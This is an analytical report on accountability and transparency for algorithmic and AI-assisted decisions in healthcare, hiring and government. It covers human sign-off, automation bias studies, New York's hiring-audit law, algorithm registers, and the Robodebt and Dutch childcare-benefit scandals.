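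Medicare has good reasons to start WISeR with these services, since it has had serious problems with waste and fraud in skin substitutes, and the program excludes emergency care. Most of the patients can also wait more easily than someone whose nursing home bill grows every day. But the companies earn a share of the money their reviews save. Although Medicare adjusts the payment for quality and can audit their decisions, a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges can still count as a saving.

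The six questions give different answers for the three arrangements:

| | Private Medicare plan | State home-care formula | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The insurer; its medical director for clinical accuracy | The state agency | Medicare, and the company it hires |
| For what? | Each refusal; less clearly for the prediction | Each person's hours or budget, and the formula itself | Each refusal and the company's overall performance |
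| To whom? | Appeal bodies and Medicare; courts, on a narrow set of claims | Hearing officers and courts | Appeal bodies and courts for Medicare; Medicare for the company |
| By what standard? | Medicare's criteria, applied to the individual | Medicaid law, due process and rules on public notice | Medicare's criteria |
| With what consequence? | Payment for care; penalties from Medicare; possibly contract damages | Restored care; an order to stop using or repair the formula | Payment for care; lower pay or removal for the company |
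| With what information and authority? | The insurer controls the tool; the patient sees little of it | The state controls the formula; a court can force it open | The company runs the tool; Medicare can audit it |

The state formulas do best on the second question because a court could judge both the formula and one person's budget. Under the other two arrangements, a patient can win an appeal and get the care even if the tool doesn't change.

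Regulators could fix part of this without seeing any source code. Each year, independent physicians could review 400 randomly chosen refusals that nobody had appealed. If they disagreed with 80 of them, the insurer's true error rate on such refusals would probably lie between 16 and 24 per cent. The medical director would have to publish the result. If the rate exceeded a limit set in advance, the director would also have to reopen the other refusals at the insurer's expense. Patients who were too ill to appeal would then have some chance of getting the care or being reimbursed for it.

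## Does human sign-off make someone accountable?

The law most often assigns responsibility for an AI-assisted decision by leaving the final decision to a human. In California, for example, only a physician or similar professional may refuse care. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the judge's discretion to guard against a faulty risk score, and HeartWise's licence left the final decision to the clinic. The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 advice calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, questions whether physicians can still do the checking that this approach assumes.

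A court or medical board can call the person who signed off on a decision, ask for reasons and impose a penalty. But under Bovens's definition of accountability, people answer for their own conduct, and someone who approves hundreds of AI outputs a day may have done little except sign.

### What the person who signs needs

Suppose an insurer's software proposes which claims to refuse, and a doctor has to approve each refusal. It is fair to hold the doctor accountable for a wrong refusal only if they have relevant information that the software lacks, such as what the patient's own doctor said on the phone. A reviewer who has only the software's inputs can do little more than repeat its prediction, probably less accurately.

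The doctor also needs time to read each file. At ten minutes a file, a doctor can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so an insurer that assigns 400 a day has in effect decided to leave most of them unread. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals prepared by an automated system. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care.

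Competence means knowing both the medicine and the software's typical mistakes. The doctor must also have the authority to reject the software's answer and be able to do so without risking their pay or job. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that employees who departed from nH Predict's output risked dismissal. If that is true, those employees' freedom to disagree was mainly formal.

The debate about autonomous weapons produced a similar standard, "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe it as a combination of understanding a system, being able to intervene, and being able to trace responsibility to a person. They add that it still has no universally accepted definition and that its supporters disagree about how to apply it.

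### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

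These duties cover most of what the insurer's doctor needs, but they set no minimum time for a decision and do not expressly forbid employers from penalising people who override the system. The duty on automation bias is also modest, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess such requirements. For example, an inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button, but not that anyone would press it in time.

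Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each independently missed 30 per cent of false matches, both would miss only 9 per cent. But if both compare the same two photographs, they may mistake the same resemblance for a match, and the figure could be close to 30 per cent. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two can work for the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator.

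The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum when it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not cover cases where a false match can put someone in jail.

### What people do with wrong advice

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and an agency can avoid most of these restrictions by adding a person who approves every decision. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none of them defines the term precisely.

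Green mainly objects that these policies ask people to do something studies show they do badly. People tend to reject good recommendations and accept poor ones. For example, police officers using live face recognition in London judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training and instructions to verify the machine's output reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Green also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting algorithms that predict better than their staff and then asking the same staff to check the predictions.

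Many policies expect explanations to help. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from one with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over. Half of them also saw heat maps of what had influenced the model. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

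| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that chance could easily explain. Heat maps are one of the weaker kinds of explanation, so a plain list of inputs might have worked better. But heat maps are common in medical software, and these did not reliably reveal the bias.

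Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

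*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, that tested whether doctors notice when an AI system deteriorates. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong, so the physicians must have rejected more than half of them to score 58 per cent. Yet only 12.5 per cent of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent did so when asked.

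The final drop was far more abrupt than most real failures, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. Even so, the result suggests that catching individual errors and noticing that a system is failing are different tasks. The second requires somebody to count errors across many cases, which a doctor seeing one patient at a time is badly placed to do.

Human review also does little to prevent discrimination. In a European Commission study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair.

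### When the model does better alone

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a model that is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Working together helped when the person was stronger, but adding the person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was stronger. The experiments varied enormously, and most predate modern language models.

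Trials with language models have given similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to help doctors make better use of AI. The doctor and a customised GPT-4 analysed each case separately, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's answer first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent without AI. The model alone scored 87 per cent, not significantly more than the doctors who used it. Among doctors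 who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases after they consulted the AI, but fell in 8 per cent. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider literature and found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may leave doctors even less to add on cases like these. But a written case gives the doctor and the model the same information. On a ward, the doctor can see that the patient is confused, while the model has only what somebody typed. The trials are therefore good evidence against paying a doctor to reread the model's inputs, but weaker evidence against letting the doctor who examined the patient decide.

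*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a test a little closer to practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients by voice while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. When the assistant was wrong, their first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8 per cent if they could not, though this difference could be due to chance. At least one author was affiliated with the assistant's maker, so an independent team should repeat the test.

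### The nearest human

If reviewers often cannot prevent a machine's mistakes, holding them responsible may mostly protect other people. Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a reviewer to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* notes that in aviation the focus on human responsibility persisted even as autopilots took over more of the flying.

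One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it was shut. The light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators then reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. They had the authority to act but lacked essential information, and the panel's designers had decided what it would show.

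Green finds the same pattern in Detroit after the arrest of Robert Williams. The technology companies blamed the police investigation, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had admitted that the system would be wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers. But a detective who has time to check an alibi and does not is also at fault, so Elish's argument should excuse only people who lacked the information, time or power to do better.

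Article 14 could make this problem worse. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter. As under the AMA's proposal, a developer could therefore protect itself by writing instructions that a busy nurse could not follow.

### Jurors and the radiologist who disagrees

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how the public assigns blame in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the participants learned about AI. These percentages sided with the patient:

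| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56 | 65 |
| The AI also missed it | 50 | 64 |
| The AI flagged it | 73 | 79 |

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein stresses that a radiologist who missed something the AI had found was at greater legal risk than one who had worked without AI. If the AI had missed it too, that gave the radiologist no significant protection.

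This encourages defensive practice. Suppose software flags 100 scans, of which 10 show a real bleed. A radiologist who dismisses one of those 10 may face a jury. Ordering another scan for all 100 patients would inconvenience the 90 without a bleed and expose them to extra radiation, but they are unlikely to sue. If radiologists respond by never dismissing a flag, the hospital pays for a human check that no longer filters out false alarms.

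Jurors in such a case hear only about the one flag that was right, although nine others were wrong. Penn State reports that jurors were less inclined to find the radiologist liable when they learned the AI's error rates. Courts should therefore hear those rates, and hospitals need to measure them.

The team also tested whether jurors judged a radiologist differently for reading a scan both before and after the AI did. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a mock trial with nearly 300 jurors in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly called the scan normal. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only after the AI, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the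 AI misses something.

A double reading may also impress jurors more than it helps patients. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, and in the final block they did worse, at 52 per cent against 65. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two orders, though doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Green cites earlier studies in which a preliminary decision helped, so the order may matter more for some tasks than others. A hospital should not require two readings of every scan merely because the practice looks careful in court.

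### When reviewers do catch errors

The best counterexample to Green's pessimism comes from child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave them wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they did not depend on the score.

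Warnings about particular cases may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in using AI had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Half learned how accurate ChatGPT usually was and saw a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the verdicts of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

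That result is useful and comes from a much more recent model, but it relies partly on machines to check a machine. The warning would fail if all four models made the same mistake. Real errors are also rarer than one case in two, and people who see mostly green lights may stop looking at them.

Reviewers therefore seem most useful when they have evidence of their own, when they are better than the machine at the task, or when something alerts them to a doubtful case. A judge who hears from the defendant and the lawyers has such evidence, unlike the insurer's doctor with 400 files. Even so, judges' overrides of risk scores have a mixed record.

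### Alternatives to trusting the signature

Hospitals and courts can test the person and the system together instead of assuming that each will correct the other. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, 2026) describes such a test in 16 Kenyan clinics with more than 9,600 patients. Clinicians worked with or without a language model that suggested diagnoses and treatments and warned of possible mistakes. A panel that did not know who had used AI rated the AI group's treatment plans and records better. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of the AI group's patients and 2.0 per cent of the others, a difference that was not significant.

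Such a trial measures what matters to patients, but it is slow and may miss small effects. Detecting a modest change in rare outcomes, such as deaths, might take more than 100,000 patients. The trial's results also apply only to the software version and way of working it tested, so a hospital that doubles each doctor's caseload can't rely on them.

Sampling is cheaper and can continue as the software changes. Independent experts can recheck a random selection of decisions, as Utah's physicians do with AI prescriptions. The sample should include decisions in which the reviewer agreed with the machine, because automation bias would be hidden there. An organisation can also plant errors, as airport security services do by inserting false images of weapons into luggage X-rays. If an insurer planted 50 wrong refusals and its doctors caught 15, their true detection rate would probably lie between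 19 and 44 per cent, which is too low for their review to count as a safeguard. The insurer would have to withdraw the planted refusals before they reached patients. The Parliament Magazine has published an argument that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight, and planted errors would be a practical way to run them.

Neither method compensates a patient, which is the main reason to make the deployer liable. An employer usually pays for its employees' negligence. But a doctor who did everything a reasonable person could do in the time available was not negligent, so the patient must instead prove that the employer organised the work badly. A law could make the hospital or insurer liable without that proof, since it chose the software, the caseload and the staff. The hospital or insurer could then recover the money from the developer if a fault in the model caused the harm.

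Green would bar an agency from using an algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved a written justification for it. The justification would need evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that any human oversight works. The requirement would delay useful systems as well as bad ones, so it suits courts and police forces better than a hospital that wants to try a low-risk tool for a month.

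Deployers are likely to object that reviewers will become careless if they never have to pay compensation. Few employees pay it now, and professional boards can still discipline a careless doctor whose hospital compensates the patient. Before disciplining anyone, a board should ask the employer about the reviewer's caseload, the information on the screen, and what happened to the last person who overruled the system.

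## Do transparency and accountability rules work in practice?

A disclosure rule can fail because organisations ignore it, because nobody uses what they publish, or because using it changes nothing. Most studies look only at whether organisations obeyed. The best-studied rule is New York City's law on hiring software. Losing a job offer is less serious than going to jail, but the law requires an independent audit, a public summary and a notice to the person affected, all of which legislators also propose for courts and hospitals.

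### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If software advances 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The law does not forbid low ratios. Employers only have to publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

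For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Some were in page footers or mixed in with privacy policies and diversity statements.

Nobody outside the employers can tell whether the 95 per cent that posted nothing broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers use identical software, the rules may cover only one of them, depending on how their managers say they make decisions. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may think its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that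 answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market scored below that. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and did not post it. Withholding an audit may make business sense, because the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or about $547,500 a year, while a low ratio on the employer's own website could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case.

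For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, including some from about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Most reported no ratio below 0.8, but many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and including them could change the result. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 100 applicants, half of them women, did not state their sex. If the software advanced 25 of those men and 15 of those women, the totals would be 75 of 150 men and 57 of 150 women, and the true ratio would be 0.76.

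None of the audits that Wright and colleagues read explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Employers generally do not have to offer an alternative to the software, and an applicant who got one would not know whether the human reviewers were more biased. The researchers found a little evidence that the law changed employers' conduct. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, but nobody knows whether its hiring became fairer as a result.

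### The complaints that never arrived

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants seldom know that software rejected them. When auditors working for the New York State Comptroller tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

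The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Because these companies had published audits, they were probably not the worst offenders.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than handle complaints. The first argument is weak, because a department that rarely looks for violations will find little evidence of them. The argument about resources is fairer. The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations, but it declined to research why so few people complained or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint.

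A tougher department may soon show how much of the problem was due to weak enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes its larger budget, its new research division and its commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But some employers will still say that their tools aren't covered because a manager's opinion counted for more than the score. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and publishing all the audits in one place. Some employers would then have to audit tools that barely affect their decisions, but that seems reasonable if it makes clear who has to comply.

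### Registers of government algorithms

Britain's government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies use this template to describe what an algorithmic tool does and why they use it, and the government publishes the records in a public register. Filling it in was voluntary at first. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025. Of these, 53 had appeared in the previous twelve months, after ministers made the standard mandatory for central departments, and about six in the two and a half years before that. The total reached 125 in 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

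The government also met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool its departments had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages the wider public sector, including police forces and local councils, to take part but does not require it. Public bodies may also withhold information that would harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people cheat. Some secrecy is sensible, because fraudsters could evade a detector if they knew its rules, but the exemptions are most likely to hide the tools that can lead to an arrest.

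A register that relies on agencies to report their own AI tools cannot show how many are missing. City & State (2026) reports that New York's state comptroller criticised New York City for relying on agencies to declare what AI they use, though the city pointed out that its latest annual list was the longest yet. Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. Researchers found many of these statements hard to locate or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

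It is less clear whether anyone uses the British records. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* mentions an evaluation in March 2026 of how well the records increase public understanding of, and trust in, government algorithms. Understanding is a good aim, but trust is an odd measure of success, because an accurate record of a bad tool ought to reduce it. It would be more useful to count how often journalists, courts or auditors relied on a record to question a tool, and to track what the department did in response.

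### What AI companies volunteer

Companies that build foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, decide for themselves much of what they publish. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored these companies' transparency out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Alexander Wan and colleagues reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models.

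The 2025 edition added companies and changed some of the questions, which explains part of the fall. But Meta, which was in both editions, dropped from 60 to 31, and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some of the earlier rise had come from companies giving the researchers new information when asked. Public comparison can evidently lead a company to disclose more, but the company can disclose less the following year without breaking any law.

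A high score also does not mean that a model is safe. The index measures whether a company disclosed information, so a developer could earn points by publishing poor test results. That is how a transparency index should work, but a hospital buying an AI product should not treat the score as a quality rating.

### Medical devices and health records

Makers of medical devices face more demanding rules than makers of foundation models, yet their public documents often omit basic information. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices. Only 3.6 per cent reported the race or ethnicity of the people the device was tested on, and 81.6 per cent did not report their ages. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) scored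 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale and found an average of 3.3. The average rose by less than one point after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good practice in 2021.

The FDA also sees confidential files, so it may know much more about a device than the public does. If so, the public summaries are a poor guide to how carefully the agency checked the device. But a hospital with mostly elderly patients cannot tell from most summaries whether anyone tested the device on people over 80.

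Another federal rule gave hospitals some of the information they lacked. From January 2025, developers of certified health-record software had to let users see 31 kinds of "source attributes" for the predictive models they supplied. These included each model's inputs, its intended use, uses to avoid, and how well it had performed in tests.

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement began to apply, the federal health department proposed abolishing it as part of a broader cut in the rules for health-record software. The proposal does not itself repeal the rule, but it gives developers little reason to improve the information they provide. Few busy doctors are likely to read 31 entries about an alarm, so a shorter list might have been better. But abolishing the list would also take it away from the few people in each hospital who choose the software and set its thresholds.

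### Looking for accountability in 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to test several sets of rules. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, they kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams and deliberate misuse, among other cases. They used software to search the reports for signs that the organisation had followed the EU AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary American framework from NIST. For example, they treated words about a recall or shutdown as evidence that the organisation had withdrawn the system.

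In 77.1 per cent of incidents, the search found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system goes on sale. It found evidence of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before risky uses of personal data, in 0.4 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of how many organisations broke the law. News reports about incidents such as wrongful arrests seldom mention compliance paperwork, and companies do not normally have to publish their impact assessments. The GDPR applied to only 219 of the incidents, and the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems applied to none, because the EU has delayed those duties.

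Mumtaz and colleagues compared 24 incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring with 456 that outsiders found. They judged that the AI Act's monitoring duty was at least partly met in 87.5 per cent of the first group and 5.3 per cent of the second. They warn that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that the way an incident came to light was part of the test for monitoring, so an organisation that found its own fault would do well almost by definition.

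Two simpler findings are more useful. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers found 95 per cent of the incidents. This share is surely too high for AI failures in general, because faults that companies quietly fix rarely reach a public database. In 57.5 per cent of incidents, the reports mentioned a recall, suspension or removal, usually after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. These keyword searches can make mistakes, and nobody has yet checked their results against the judgement of legal experts. Still, the second figure suggests that exposure often leads an organisation to stop using a system.

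### How two harmful schemes ended

Exposure can also take years to work. In 2016 Australia's government fully launched a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The software, which was much simpler than modern AI, took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The government demanded the money back unless the person could disprove that figure, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

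Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many false debts, and critics had explained the arithmetic behind them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year but did not say whether the debts were legal. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that they were not. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department did not file the appeals that would have led to a public ruling, so the department could continue to send the same demands to everyone else.

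Litigation finally stopped it. Deanna Amato, a local government employee, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. A class action followed, and the government refunded hundreds of millions of dollars.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A risk model helped choose which applications to check, and it treated lack of Dutch nationality as one indicator of risk. Officials' reading of the law also caused harm. They took it to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid some small part of the childcare bill had to repay the whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

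| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Warning inside government | Lawyers, 2014 | A tax authority lawyer, 2017 |
| Ombudsman | Left legality open, 2017 | Found unfair treatment and urged compensation, 2017 |
| What forced a change | A court case, 2019 | Journalists, persistent members of parliament and parents' lawyers, mainly 2018 to 2020 |
| Money for victims | Refunds, A$112 million in compensation, and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 for each parent recognised as a victim |
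| Consequences for those in charge | Twelve current and former officials found in breach of the public service code, 2024 | The cabinet resigned in January 2021; the tax authority paid fines |

The personal consequences were mild. Most of the Australian officials had left the public service before the findings, so they could no longer be demoted or fined. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned but remained in office after the next election. The fines on the Dutch tax authority moved public money from one part of the state to another.

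No algorithm register or routine disclosure rule ended either scheme. *Designing transparency for government AI* argues that publishing information about such tools in advance could have reduced the harm. That is probably true of the Dutch case, because parents did not know that the model used nationality. Publishing the Robodebt formula would have added little after early 2017. Victims needed to see the government's legal advice and the tribunal's decisions, which could have helped them win.

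### Is transparency the wrong ideal?

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford drew a similar distinction in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which disputes the idea that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. Of the ten limitations the paper lists, the most relevant to Robodebt is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If nobody can punish or change a system, exposing it may achieve nothing and make its critics cynical. Organisations can also hide important facts among many trivial ones. Disclosure can harm people, for example by revealing private information about them. It can also leave individuals to find, understand and act on information themselves, as New York's law does with job applicants.

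Ananny and Crawford also doubt, as Kroll and colleagues do, that reading source code is enough, and they point out that a system may have changed since someone documented it. They argue that an algorithmic system includes people and institutions as well as code, so inspecting the software may miss the cause of a problem. The Dutch affair supports this argument, since much of the damage came from a repayment rule that had nothing to do with the model.

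Defenders of transparency can reply that these examples show bad enforcement, and that a rule that lets employers decide whether it applies, and sends complaints to the wrong office, is not a fair test of transparency. The best evidence for this reply comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, much as New York employers do. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject to random checks. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

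Disclosure has also changed AI products without a legal penalty. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, which were highest for darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the software again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions, which cut the error rate for those women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, now did worse than software from the three companies it had named. The researchers had published one clear number for each company, and the companies could fix the fault with little sacrifice.

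Those conditions are less common in government. Australia expected Robodebt to save large sums, so admitting the fault was expensive, and people on benefits could not switch to another provider. In Idaho, a court forced the state to disclose its home-care formula, and the disclosure worked because the same court could then order the state to fix the formula. The defenders seem right that better enforcement would improve most of these rules. Ananny and Crawford are right that enforcement has to include the power to change the system, because an employer that fully complied with New York's law could still publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, at least until someone brought a discrimination case.

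### Colorado's law and the politics of delay

A rule also has to last long enough for someone to enforce it. In May 2024, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI, covering important decisions in fields such as healthcare, insurance, housing and employment. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most deployers also had to assess a system's effects regularly, tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision, and explain any refusal. People could correct wrong data and appeal a refusal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

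Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act with open reservations about its effect on business, and he expected legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on a revision in spring 2025, and one of the law's sponsors blocked an attempt to delay it. In a special session that August, legislators abandoned a compromise and postponed the start to 30 June 2026. According to Axios, more than a hundred companies and organisations had hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the bill. President Trump criticised the law in an executive order in December 2025, and xAI sued to block it in April 2026.

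In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps the notices, the explanations and the rights to correct data and ask for human review. It drops the impact assessments and the general duty to take care against discrimination.

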